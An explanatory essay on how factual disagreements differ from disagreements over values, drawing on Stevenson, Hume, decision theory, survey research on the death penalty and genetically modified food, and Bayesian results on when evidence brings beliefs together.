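# Factual beliefs and value preferences: why evidence settles some disagreements and not others

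## What separates a factual belief from a value preference?

People who disagree about what to do may disagree about facts, values, or both. A factual belief is a view about how the world is, was or will be, and observations can make it more or less probable. A value preference, or value for short, is a view about what is worth having, protecting or avoiding, and how much it matters compared with other things. No observation tests a value directly. Philosophers have argued over this difference since at least the eighteenth century. It matters in practice because people can often settle a purely factual disagreement by checking the evidence, but those who disagree about what is important may still disagree after studying the same facts.

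Most disputes involve both factual beliefs and value preferences. In *Facts and Values* (1963), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson imagined a union representative and a company representative arguing over whether workers should be paid more. They may disagree about facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are faring, and how far the company could raise wages and still make a profit. Price surveys and the company's accounts bear on these questions. But one representative also favors the raise and the other opposes it, which is a different kind of disagreement from one about prices.

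"The company ought to raise wages" is a policy position, a view about what should be done, and it rests on both factual beliefs and values. Suppose the union's representative believes that prices have risen by a tenth since the last settlement and thinks that the workers' standard of living should not fall. The argument for the raise would fail if prices had stood still or if the representative did not mind the workers growing poorer.

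Wanting the raise is probably an instrumental preference: the representative wants it because of a belief that it will bring about something else. If the representative learned that higher wages would close the factory, they might stop wanting the raise but care just as much about the workers. That concern, if it serves no further purpose, is a terminal value, something a person values for its own sake. Stevenson gives the example of a child who stops wanting to touch a live coal on coming to believe that it will burn. The child already disliked pain and has learned something about coals. Evidence can change many wants in this way because many wants are instrumental.

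### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Disagreement in belief occurs when one person believes something, another believes something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone. Doctors who disagree in this way about the cause of an illness hold beliefs that cannot both be true. Disagreement in attitude occurs when one person favours something that another disfavours, or favours less, and neither will let the matter rest. By "attitude" Stevenson meant any psychological disposition to be for or against something, from love and hate to mild approval. Two friends who want to have dinner together, but at different restaurants, disagree in attitude because their wishes cannot both be met.

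The clause about not letting the matter rest looks odd at first, since two people who have never met can hold incompatible views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* suggests that Stevenson meant disagreement as an activity people engage in, and would still have granted that strangers with clashing attitudes are in a state of disagreement.

People can be right or wrong about attitudes. Stevenson gives the example of two people who disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. They disagree in belief, though both may loathe the tax, and a count of the votes will show who was right. He remarked that people can have opposed beliefs about attitudes without having opposed attitudes, just as they can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. Similarly, if the company's representative in the wage dispute insists that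 most of the workers would happily accept present pay, a ballot can test that claim, but it would not settle whether present pay is fair.

People can share values while disagreeing about facts, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two medical researchers. In one version, both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a proposed treatment would work, so their argument depends on evidence about the treatment. In another, they agree that one treatment may cure one disease and a second treatment another, but disagree about which disease should get the limited money. Trial results they already agree on will not help them settle that disagreement.

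The word "attitude" covers instrumental preferences as well as terminal values. The researchers in the first version may take opposite sides on the treatment, and so disagree in attitude by Stevenson's definition, even though they differ only in a factual belief. A disagreement in attitude about a policy therefore doesn't by itself prove that people hold different values.

Stevenson thought disagreement in attitude plays the main role in ethical arguments, for two reasons. First, it determines which facts are relevant. For example, if a company in a wage dispute points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants now. Second, it determines when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even though the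 two sides may still disagree about them. If they agree on every fact but still want different wages, neither will think the dispute is over. They may look for more facts, appeal to each other's emotions, accept arbitration, or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

Stevenson held only that people who shared all their factual beliefs might still differ in their attitudes. Differences of temperament, early training or social status could leave two people in disagreement even if both knew the complete scientific truth and reasoned without error. He declined to guess how often this happens. He accepted, as a useful working maxim, that full agreement on the facts will always bring agreement on values, because assuming this leads people to look for errors in their beliefs, but he saw no evidence that made it probable. His 1944 book *Ethics and Language* allowed that some ethical disputes may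 have no rational resolution, and Yale denied him tenure, apparently on those grounds.

### Direction of fit

The usual explanation of why observation bears on beliefs but not, in the same way, on wants starts from an example in the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. At the end, the two lists may contain the same words. But suppose one of them includes "butter" and there is no butter in the basket. If it is the shopper's list, he made a mistake in his shopping and should go back for the butter. If it is the detective's record, the record is wrong, and the detective should correct it by crossing out the word rather than by putting butter in the basket.

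Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998) explains. A belief resembles the detective's record, because the believer should change it when it does not match the world. A desire is more like the shopper's list, since a mismatch gives the person something to do rather than a mistake to correct. Learning that workers are going hungry refutes the belief that they are well fed, but it does not refute the wish that they were, and it usually gives the person with that wish a reason to act.

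This picture has proved hard to turn into a strict definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to persist and to dispose its holder to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants the team to win, but stops wanting it as soon as the team starts losing. Smith could reply that only perceptions the person accepts as accurate should count, but this would make the definition circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is already a belief.

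This is a good objection to direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires are. It is much weaker against the shopping list as a guide to who should correct what, since Sobel and Copp themselves agree that different standards govern belief and desire. A separate objection to the distinction between facts and values itself is that some words and judgments mix description and evaluation too thoroughly for anyone to separate them.

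### Two passages in Hume

The modern idea of direction of fit descends from an argument by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the two most famous passages on the subject, which readers often confuse, though one is about desires and the other is about arguments.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason discovers what is true or false, including which causes have which effects. A passion, his word for any feeling or desire, does not represent anything. Someone who is angry is no more making a claim about the world than someone who is thirsty or more than five feet tall. Since a passion makes no claim, it cannot be false, and reason cannot contradict it. Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as with fear of an imaginary danger,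 or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the fault strictly lies in the judgment and not in the passion.

Hume argued that someone who preferred "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" would not be acting contrary to reason. Nor would someone who chose their own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, so the argument applies to selfless preferences as well as selfish ones.

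Hume held that a preference contains no error of fact or reasoning if it rests on no false belief and does not lead the person to choose unsuitable means of satisfying it. Others may still find the preference unacceptable and condemn it, but on his view they cannot do so by showing that the person is mistaken. His argument leaves open whether they can criticise it in some other way.

Hume also saw that his view allows evidence to change many preferences. Someone who longs for a fruit because they believe it is delicious will stop longing for it when they learn it is not. Hume called willing an action purely as a means to an end "only secondary", because it stops as soon as the person learns that the action does not produce that end. These are instrumental preferences, which Hume described two centuries before Stevenson's example of the child and the live coal.

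Hume closes the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* with a passage on moral arguments. He observes that writers on morality state what is and is not the case for a while, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". The change is easy to miss. But Hume argues that because "ought" expresses a new relation, a writer who introduces it should explain how it can follow from statements of an entirely different kind, which to him "seems altogether inconceivable".

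In the wage dispute, the slip would be to argue that because prices have risen by a tenth, the company ought to raise wages by a tenth. The premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow unless someone adds that wages ought to keep pace with prices. The company's representative can then accept the price figures and reject that addition. Facts can still bear on what people ought to do, as Hume's remark allows, because the repaired argument needs both the price figures and the claim about what wages ought to do.

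Just before this passage, Hume made a stronger claim, which a reader can reject while accepting his point about "ought". He wrote that people who examine a wilful murder from every side will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no fact that is its vice. They find the vice only when they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts, deny this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes, they can treat a moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs. But they still need more than price surveys to show that wages should keep pace with prices.

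### How beliefs and values combine in a choice

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents factual beliefs and values as separate quantities in one calculation. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a claim. A utility is a number that represents how much the person values an outcome. To evaluate an action, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the person's credence that it will come about, then add up the results. The action with the highest total best fits the person's beliefs and values taken together.

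Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier that costs 10 million and would prevent 200 million of damage if a flood came. For simplicity, at most one flood can come while the barrier stands, and all the damage would fall on households that cannot afford to rebuild. Four residents calculate the expected loss without the barrier, which is the chance of a flood times the damage, and compare it with the cost.

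| Resident | Chance of a flood | How many times the damage counts | Expected loss | Build for 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | once | 4 million | no |
| B | 10% | once | 20 million | yes |
| C | 4% | once | 8 million | no |
| D | 4% | twice | 16 million | yes |

A and B have the same values but different estimates of the river's flood risk. Records of past floods are evidence about whose estimate is closer to the truth. If the records led both to the same estimate, they would make the same decision.

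C and D already agree about the river. D counts a loss twice when it falls on a household that cannot rebuild, C counts it once, and flood records cannot settle which of them is right. Other evidence might be relevant if D doubles these losses only because of a belief that losing a house does twice as much harm to people who cannot replace it. The doubling would then be instrumental, and research on what becomes of such families could change D's mind. If D thinks the worst-off should come first however the harms compare, that research will not settle the disagreement either.

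Whether a difference in values leads to a disagreement about what to do can also depend on the facts. C favours the barrier when the chance of a flood is above 5%, and D when it is above 2.5%, so they disagree only between those figures. If new records convinced both that the chance was 6%, both would vote to build, though their values would still differ. At 2%, both would vote against. The make-up of the town matters as well. If only some of the damage fell on households that cannot rebuild, D would still favour the barrier at a 4% chance as long as those households' share of the damage was more than a quarter, which the town can measure.

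It is easy to calculate a decision from someone's beliefs and values, but hard to work out the beliefs and values from the decision. A fifth resident who put the chance of a flood at 8% and counted every loss once would also arrive at 16 million and vote to build. Nobody could distinguish this resident from D using only the vote and the total, even though D agrees with C about the chance of a flood and this resident thinks it is higher.

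## How can you tell which kind of disagreement you are having?

A hypothetical question can often reveal the beliefs and values behind a vote. The two residents who put the expected flood loss at 16 million would answer differently if asked, "Would you change your mind about the barrier if the chance of a flood were only 3%?" Only the one who counts some losses twice would say no.

This is a counterfactual question about what would follow if some fact were different. A supporter of the death penalty, for example, first names a factual belief they rely on, perhaps that the threat of execution deters murderers better than the threat of life in prison. They then suppose that this belief is false, keep their other beliefs the same, and ask themselves whether they would change their mind about the death penalty. If they would, their position depends on deterrence, and studies of murder rates bear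 on the dispute. If they would not, their position does not depend on deterrence, however often they mention it. An opponent can ask themselves whether they would accept the death penalty if it did deter murderers better.

A "no" can be misleading, because people can have more than one sufficient reason for a position. Suppose the supporter thinks that executions deter crime and that they spare the public the cost of long imprisonment, and considers either reason enough. The supporter will truthfully answer "no" when asked about each belief separately, even though the position may depend entirely on the two together. Asking the supporter to suppose that both beliefs are false avoids this problem. If the answer is still "no", the supporter has some further reason, perhaps that murderers deserve to die. If no change in the facts would alter that reason either, it is probably a terminal value.

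### Double crux

The rationality community, a loose network of people around the website LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning, has a two-person exercise for this question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches it as "double crux". A crux is a claim that, if you changed your mind about it, would also change your mind about the matter in dispute. Suppose one person believes A and the other denies it. They look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about, where both accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. Then they look for evidence about B instead of arguing about A. CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone checks it, since the two people now agree about how A depends on B.

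When B is a factual claim, a double crux is good evidence that the two people differ in belief and that no difference in their values matters to this decision. Many people who disagree will find only a claim that is a crux for one of them. The table covers the four possible pairs of answers about deterrence, assuming both people accept the evidence, whatever it turns out to be.

| Supporter would give up the death penalty if it did not deter | Opponent would accept it if it did | If it deters | If it does not deter |
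|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both support it | both oppose it |
| yes | no | they still disagree | both oppose it |
| no | yes | both support it | they still disagree |
| no | no | they still disagree | they still disagree |

In the two middle rows, whether research can end the argument depends on what it finds, so nobody can know beforehand whether it will help.

A crux can also be a value. Both people might agree that their dispute depends on whether a state may ever kill a prisoner, and no study of murder rates will help them answer that question. Finding any crux can be hard. CFAR admits that the search is the weakest part of its method and involves "some form of magic" that it has not worked out. Sabien calls the account preliminary and tentative in *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook.

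### What people say when someone asks them

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most knew little about the factual issues and said their attitude would stay the same if their belief about deterrence turned out to be wrong. When asked for their reasons, people tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross took this as a sign that the attitude did not come from reasoned beliefs, and might be an emotional expression of how people saw themselves politically.

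That is a plausible reading, but people who sincerely hold five reasons for a position would also endorse all five and say that losing one made no difference. Not everyone says "no", either. In 1991 the polling company Gallup found that 76% of its respondents favoured the death penalty. When it asked the supporters to suppose that new evidence showed no deterrent effect on murder, support fell to 52%. So about a third of the supporters were no longer willing to back the penalty without deterrence.

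Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, asked people to suppose that the benefits of genetic engineering were as great, and the risks as small, as they liked, rather than to set aside a single fact. Their 859 respondents resembled the American population in age, gender and income. Those who opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and who agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and risks, counted as "absolute" opponents. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) were opposed, and 366 of those (71%) were absolute. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found that even higher shares of those opposed to genetically engineered food were absolute opponents, at 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France,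 using representative samples of 1,599 people in all.

Taken literally, these answers mean that most opponents have a value that no fact about consequences could outweigh, but there are reasons to doubt this. In the American data, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.55 standard deviations in support for legal restrictions, against 0.12 for disgust. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and argued that perceived harm drives the moral judgements even of the "absolute" opponents. They called this absolutism empty because it rests on answers to a hypothetical question. The original team rejected their argument in a published reply. Disgust and perceived risk could each influence the other, since people who find a food disgusting may judge it dangerous for that reason. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO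 opponents don’t care about evidence*, objected to commentators who took the study to show that opposition has nothing to do with the facts.

A better test would be to change people's beliefs and watch what happens to their opposition. Scott and colleagues came close to this in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some rated ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A, before answering the questions about prohibition. The others answered first. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments first and 35% among the rest, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the absolute opponents rated even the best arguments as unpersuasive, so the pilot doesn't show whether believing the arguments would have changed their minds.

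Supporters give absolute answers as well. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, showed 636 Germans three absolute statements matching their own side. One of the supporters' statements was that genetic engineering of food plants should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. The 484 opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements on average, and the 152 supporters with 1.42 of theirs. Few supporters would probably want a crop on sale if it were certain to poison whoever ate it, so some of them were probably using the statement to say that they felt strongly.

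### Keeping a judgement after losing the reasons

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues argued with their participants face to face. In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, only 20% of participants said this was all right. When the others gave reasons, such as the danger of inbreeding, an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled them out. By the end, the share who said it was all right had risen only to 32%. Many people said they just knew it was wrong but could not explain why. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that such judgements come from a flash of revulsion and that people add the reasons later.

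Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had not believed the story. They asked 24 students how believable its details were. The students largely accepted that the pair would keep their secret, but tended to doubt that nobody would be harmed. A participant who thinks the relationship would suffer has a reason to disapprove, even if an interviewer insists that no harm was done. Others may think incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. When the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about harm and their moral standards, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

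The problem affects every use of the counterfactual question, because people are bad at setting aside what they believe. Royzman and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which participants read cases suggesting that people who like risk make better or worse firefighters. Even after the experimenters told them that this evidence was worthless, the participants judged much as if it were sound.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues note in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) that Haidt's study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it. They tried to do so and found dumbfounding, though at rates that depended on the task and the measure. In the two versions of their third study, 20% and 16% of participants were dumbfounded, or 32% and 24% counting people who only declared the act wrong without support. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, the same group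 replied to Royzman that ticking a reason on a list does not show that a person's judgement is based on it. On this evidence, some people do keep judgements for which they can find no reason, but Haidt's 68% is much too high an estimate of how many.

### Sorting statements into facts and opinions

The counterfactual question is useful only to people who can recognize a factual claim. Heiphetz, Spelke and colleagues (2013), in *The development of reasoning about beliefs*, tested this ability in 107 children aged five to ten and 59 adults. They described two characters who disagreed, for instance over whether germs are very big or very small, and asked whether only one or both could be right. The table shows the share of trials on which people answered "only one".

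| Age group | Facts | Religious beliefs | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 years | 92% | 72% | 44% |
| 7–10 years | 88% | 47% | 10% |
| Adults | 80% | 34% | 10% |

A second experiment used an invented planet so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The order was the same, with 75% for facts, 52% for religious beliefs and 20% for preferences across all ages. Even young children treat a dispute about germs differently from a dispute about colours. But the preferences in these experiments concerned favourite colours, fruits, games and songs. People who agree that two children can both be right about the prettiest colour may not say the same about two people who disagree about abortion or the death penalty.

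Adults do worse with political statements. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted twelve claims into statements of fact and statements of opinion. A false claim still counted as a statement of fact if evidence could disprove it. Guessing would produce six right answers on average, and 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer. Only 26% recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact, perhaps because many thought it was false and called it an opinion as a polite way of saying so. Goldberg and Marquart (2024), in *That's just, like, your opinion*, found that people in ten European countries had similar difficulty with six statements about the European Union.

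Some of the American errors followed party lines. The more warmly people felt towards their own party's politicians compared with the other's, the more often they classed claims that suited their side as facts and claims that suited the other side as opinions. Civics knowledge, education and cognitive ability reduced the haphazard errors but made little difference to the partisan ones. So a person's confidence that a dispute is "just a matter of opinion" is poor evidence that it is about values.

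### Hard cases

Some factual claims are impossible to test. Suppose two historians disagree about whether a man hanged two centuries ago was guilty, and no records survive. This is a disagreement in belief, because he either committed the crime or did not. If both would call the hanging unjust only if he was innocent, the counterfactual question correctly identifies his guilt as the point they disagree on, even though no evidence will ever settle it. Religious disputes may look like matters of taste for a similar reason. There cannot be both exactly one god and many, yet adults in the first experiment by Heiphetz and colleagues usually said both sides of a religious disagreement could be right. Perhaps some of them meant nobody could prove either side wrong.

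Like Stevenson's claim about voters and the tax, "Most Americans oppose genetically modified food" is a factual claim about people's preferences that a survey can test. Whether it matters to a dispute depends on who is arguing. A legislator who thinks the law should follow public opinion might drop a proposed ban on learning that most voters wanted the food on sale, but one who thinks the technology is wrong in itself would not. Scott and colleagues included the statement that genetic engineering would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise, which separates these two views.

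Forecasts are hard to classify because nothing observable today can settle them. Mettler and Mondak treat predictive statements as borderline, such as the claim that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, which most respondents in an earlier survey called an opinion. But past cases can make a forecast more or less probable, so it is a factual belief. Their own survey of twelve statements included the claim that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour is essential for the health of the American economy, which they classed as an opinion. That claim combines a forecast about what would happen without the increase with a judgement about what makes an economy healthy. Asking for a threshold can help separate the two kinds of disagreement: how likely would job losses have to be before you opposed the increase? Two people who give the same threshold but different probabilities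 disagree about the forecast. If only their thresholds differ, they probably disagree about how much the losses matter.

People who say "I would oppose it whatever the benefits" can also be sincere but mistaken, because they are predicting their own behavior, and that prediction is a factual belief. Scott and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner in which people who called a value absolute were willing to set it aside given a strong enough argument. They also note that many American packaged foods contain genetically modified corn or soybeans, so many opponents of genetically modified food probably eat it, perhaps without knowing.

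Sometimes the "no" is accurate but the question left out the reason that mattered. In a 2019 conference talk, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to arguments against the moral objection. So someone whom no health benefit would sway might still reconsider if they came to doubt that the technology is unnatural. A "yes" can also mislead. Some of the supporters who told Gallup they would stop supporting the death penalty if it did not deter murder might have found, after reading the studies, that they still wanted murderers executed.

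## When does evidence bring factual beliefs together, and when does it fail?

Suppose Ruth thinks a factory is probably leaking waste into a river, and Peter thinks it probably isn't. More evidence should bring them together, and often it will. But how far each of them moves depends on what they think the evidence means, and they may disagree about that too.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of how a credence should change in response to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, and a credence of 0.1 to odds of 1/9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

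new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Ruth starts with a credence of 0.9 that the factory is leaking, and Peter with 0.1. An inspector visits six times and files a bad report each time. Both think a bad report is three times as likely if the factory is leaking as if it is clean. They also treat the reports as independent, meaning that one report wouldn't help predict the next for someone who already knew whether the factory was leaking. The six reports therefore multiply each person's odds by 3⁶, or 729. Ruth's odds rise from 9 to 6,561, a credence of about 0.9998. Peter's rise from 1/9 to 81, a credence of about 0.988.

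The inspections multiplied Ruth's and Peter's odds by the same number, so Ruth's odds are still 81 times Peter's. Their credences converge only because both approach 1, where a large difference in odds makes little difference to the probability.

Peter may instead think the inspector never visits and files good or bad reports at random. A bad report is then equally probable whether or not the factory is leaking, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his belief doesn't change. Or he may think the inspector takes bribes from leaking factories and condemns clean ones that refuse to pay. If that makes a bad report three times as probable when the factory is clean, the ratio is 1/3, and each bad report makes him more confident that the factory is clean.

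| Bad reports | Ruth (ratio 3) | Peter, if he trusts the inspector (3) | Peter, if he thinks the reports are random (1) | Peter, if he thinks the inspector is corrupt (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.9986 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.988 | 0.1 | 0.00015 |

Peter applies Bayes' rule correctly in all three of his columns, so Ruth will not find a mistake by checking his arithmetic. She would have to change his mind about the inspector, which is a separate factual question.

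### Two theorems about agreement

Two famous theorems give conditions under which people who reason by Bayes' rule must agree. *Change My View?* (2026) treats both as formal versions of the natural hope that discussion will give people the same evidence, and that this will lead them to agree.

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared evidence can bring together two people with very different expectations about an endless series of observations, as long as neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible. If both see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule, their probabilities for everything still to come will almost certainly get as close together as you like. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, writing that all rational "(and not too opinionated)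 agents will agree given enough common data".

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting heads on about 11% of flips and the other on about 89%. After 600 flips, they put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 63.5% and 64.7%. But the probabilities they give that the long-run share of heads is above about 64% still differ by 23 percentage points. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias.)

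The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and it requires both people to see all the same evidence. It also covers only forecasts of further observations. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that people can agree on these forecasts and still disagree about what explains the observations. For example, economists might agree on what the next ten studies of similar policies will find but disagree about what the policy under debate would do.

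The other theorem covers people who have seen different evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors (the credences they hold before getting any evidence), and their current credences for an event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

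Suppose two doctors both start with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has a disease. Each runs a different test, and they then tell each other their new credences, 0.8 and 0.3. Because they started from the same credence, each can work out how strong the other's result was. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a likelihood ratio of 4, and moving from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a ratio of 3/7. If the tests are independent, both doctors should multiply their starting odds by both ratios, which brings them to odds of 12/7, or a credence of about 0.63.

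Ruth and Peter started with different priors, so Aumann's theorem, which assumes equal priors, does not apply to them. Economists often justify that assumption by arguing that long shared experience would have made people's priors equal, but this argument is only as reliable as the results on merging.

Both theorems concern the probabilities people give to events, not their utilities. Residents C and D of the town with the flood barrier already agree about the river, which is the most either theorem could guarantee, and they still vote differently. Common knowledge does not make preferences converge either. Stevenson's two friends can each know which restaurant the other prefers, and know that the other knows, without either having made a mistake.

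### How a factual dispute stays open

Evidence can't raise a probability of exactly zero, because the odds are also zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who starts at one in a million would think the claim more likely than not after thirteen reports like the inspector's. The statistician Leonard Savage accordingly claimed only that people will eventually learn the truth if they start by giving it a probability above zero and their observations are informative.

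This failure can be hard to notice. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 60%. Any finite run of flips is possible on both views, so no run contradicts either one, and each person can attribute a surprising run to luck. QuantEcon shows that in cases like this, beliefs can completely fail to merge, however long people watch.

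#### Different views of what the evidence means

More open-minded people can also keep disagreeing. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts mainly to different interpretations of the same information. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even a little doubt about how to interpret evidence can permanently prevent agreement.

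In the simplest example, the truth is either A or B, and each observation is either a or b. Suppose one person expects about 70% of observations to be a if the truth is A and about 30% if it is B, while another expects 75% and 25%. Each allows only a narrow margin around these figures, plus a tiny chance that the observations are uninformative, in which case all percentages of a are equally likely. The first person initially gives A a probability of 1/3, and the second gives it 2/3.

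They watch for as long as they like, and 70% of the observations are a. The person who expected 70% becomes almost certain of A. The person who expected 75% or 25% finds that the result fits neither, concludes that the observations were uninformative, and returns to a 2/3 probability of A. If the figure had been 75%, the second person would have become almost certain of A and the first would have returned to their starting probability. If it had been 50%, both would have returned to their starting probabilities. Whatever they see, their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart. Each could have predicted this, because each was nearly certain beforehand of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

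The sharp margins make this example artificial, and the general result is more qualified. For any case in which people would otherwise agree, Acemoglu and colleagues could construct a vanishingly small doubt that leaves them disagreeing in the end. Whether a particular doubt does so depends on how quickly the probability people give to results falls as those results become more surprising. Agreement survives if it falls as quickly as in a bell curve, but may not if it falls slowly. Even then, two people's beliefs can come very close for a long time before they separate.

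People are often right to suspect evidence when it becomes too surprising. Traces of nuclear material at three sites would be strong evidence that a country had a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country would suggest a faulty detector.

#### Distrust of sources

People may also learn about a source while learning from it. Suppose Ruth and Peter both begin by thinking the inspector is equally likely to be honest (likelihood ratio 3) or corrupt (likelihood ratio 1/3). After six bad reports, neither has changed their credence that the factory is leaking. But Ruth, who thought it was leaking, is now about 90% sure the inspector is honest, and Peter, who thought it was not, is about 90% sure the inspector is corrupt.

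Now the inspector files a bad report on a second factory, about which Ruth and Peter each had a credence of 0.5. If they assume that the inspector treats all factories alike, Ruth's credence rises to 0.70 and Peter's falls to 0.30. They now disagree about both the inspector and the second factory, although they started with the same opinion of each and read the same seven reports.

Distrust weakens evidence less when the suspected alternative to an honest source is a useless one. If Peter had thought the inspector equally likely to be honest or to be deciding the reports by coin toss, six bad reports would have raised his credence in the leak from 0.1 to about 0.58, because a coin toss would rarely give six bad reports in a row.

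#### Evidence that comes too late

Some evidence accumulates too slowly to help. Suppose a council has to vote this year, and two people disagree about whether a river floods on average one year in ten or one year in fifty. A flood in a given year favours one in ten by a likelihood ratio of 5, but floods are rare on either view, and a year without one is only slight evidence for one in fifty. The two would need roughly 80 years of records to get as much evidence as Ruth and Peter got from six reports if the true rate is one in ten, and roughly 130 years if it is one in fifty.

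In *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Melchior (2023) distinguishes several ways a disagreement can be impossible to settle. Sometimes the obstacle is practical, as when two people would both believe a certain expert but cannot go to ask because they have run out of petrol. Sometimes people can conceive of a decisive experiment but cannot yet perform it. And sometimes no method will ever be available, as is probably the case for the historians arguing about the man hanged two centuries ago.

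### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005), Fogelin observed that ordinary arguments depend on many shared beliefs, preferences and procedures that nobody mentions. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they look it up. It would seem bizarre to ask why anyone should trust record books. Fogelin called a disagreement "deep" when it comes from a clash between framework propositions in this shared background. He argued that reasons cannot resolve such a disagreement, even between people who are unbiased, consistent and careful, because giving someone a reason means appealing to something both people accept. He quoted Wittgenstein's example of people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist.

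Fogelin's main examples of deep disagreement are moral. People can agree about when a fetus develops a heartbeat and still disagree about whether it is a person. They can agree about the history of racial discrimination and still disagree about affirmative action quotas, because one side thinks that only individuals have moral claims and the other thinks that groups have them too. In a footnote, he added that differences in preferences can also produce deep disagreement. So people can disagree deeply about plain matters of fact, not only about values.

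Philosophers often use the age of the Earth as a case of this kind. In Melchior's version, a creationist believes on the authority of the Bible that the Earth is 6,000 years old, and a scientist believes on the evidence of geology that it is several billion. In terms of Bayes' rule, each gives the other's best evidence a likelihood ratio of about 1. Melchior notes that small changes would make the dispute easy to settle. The creationist might accept one geological method as able to override scripture, or both might trust a religious leader who was also a trained geologist. Without a method that both accept, the disagreement can continue even if neither person is stubborn or dishonest, as long as each sticks to their own standards of evidence.

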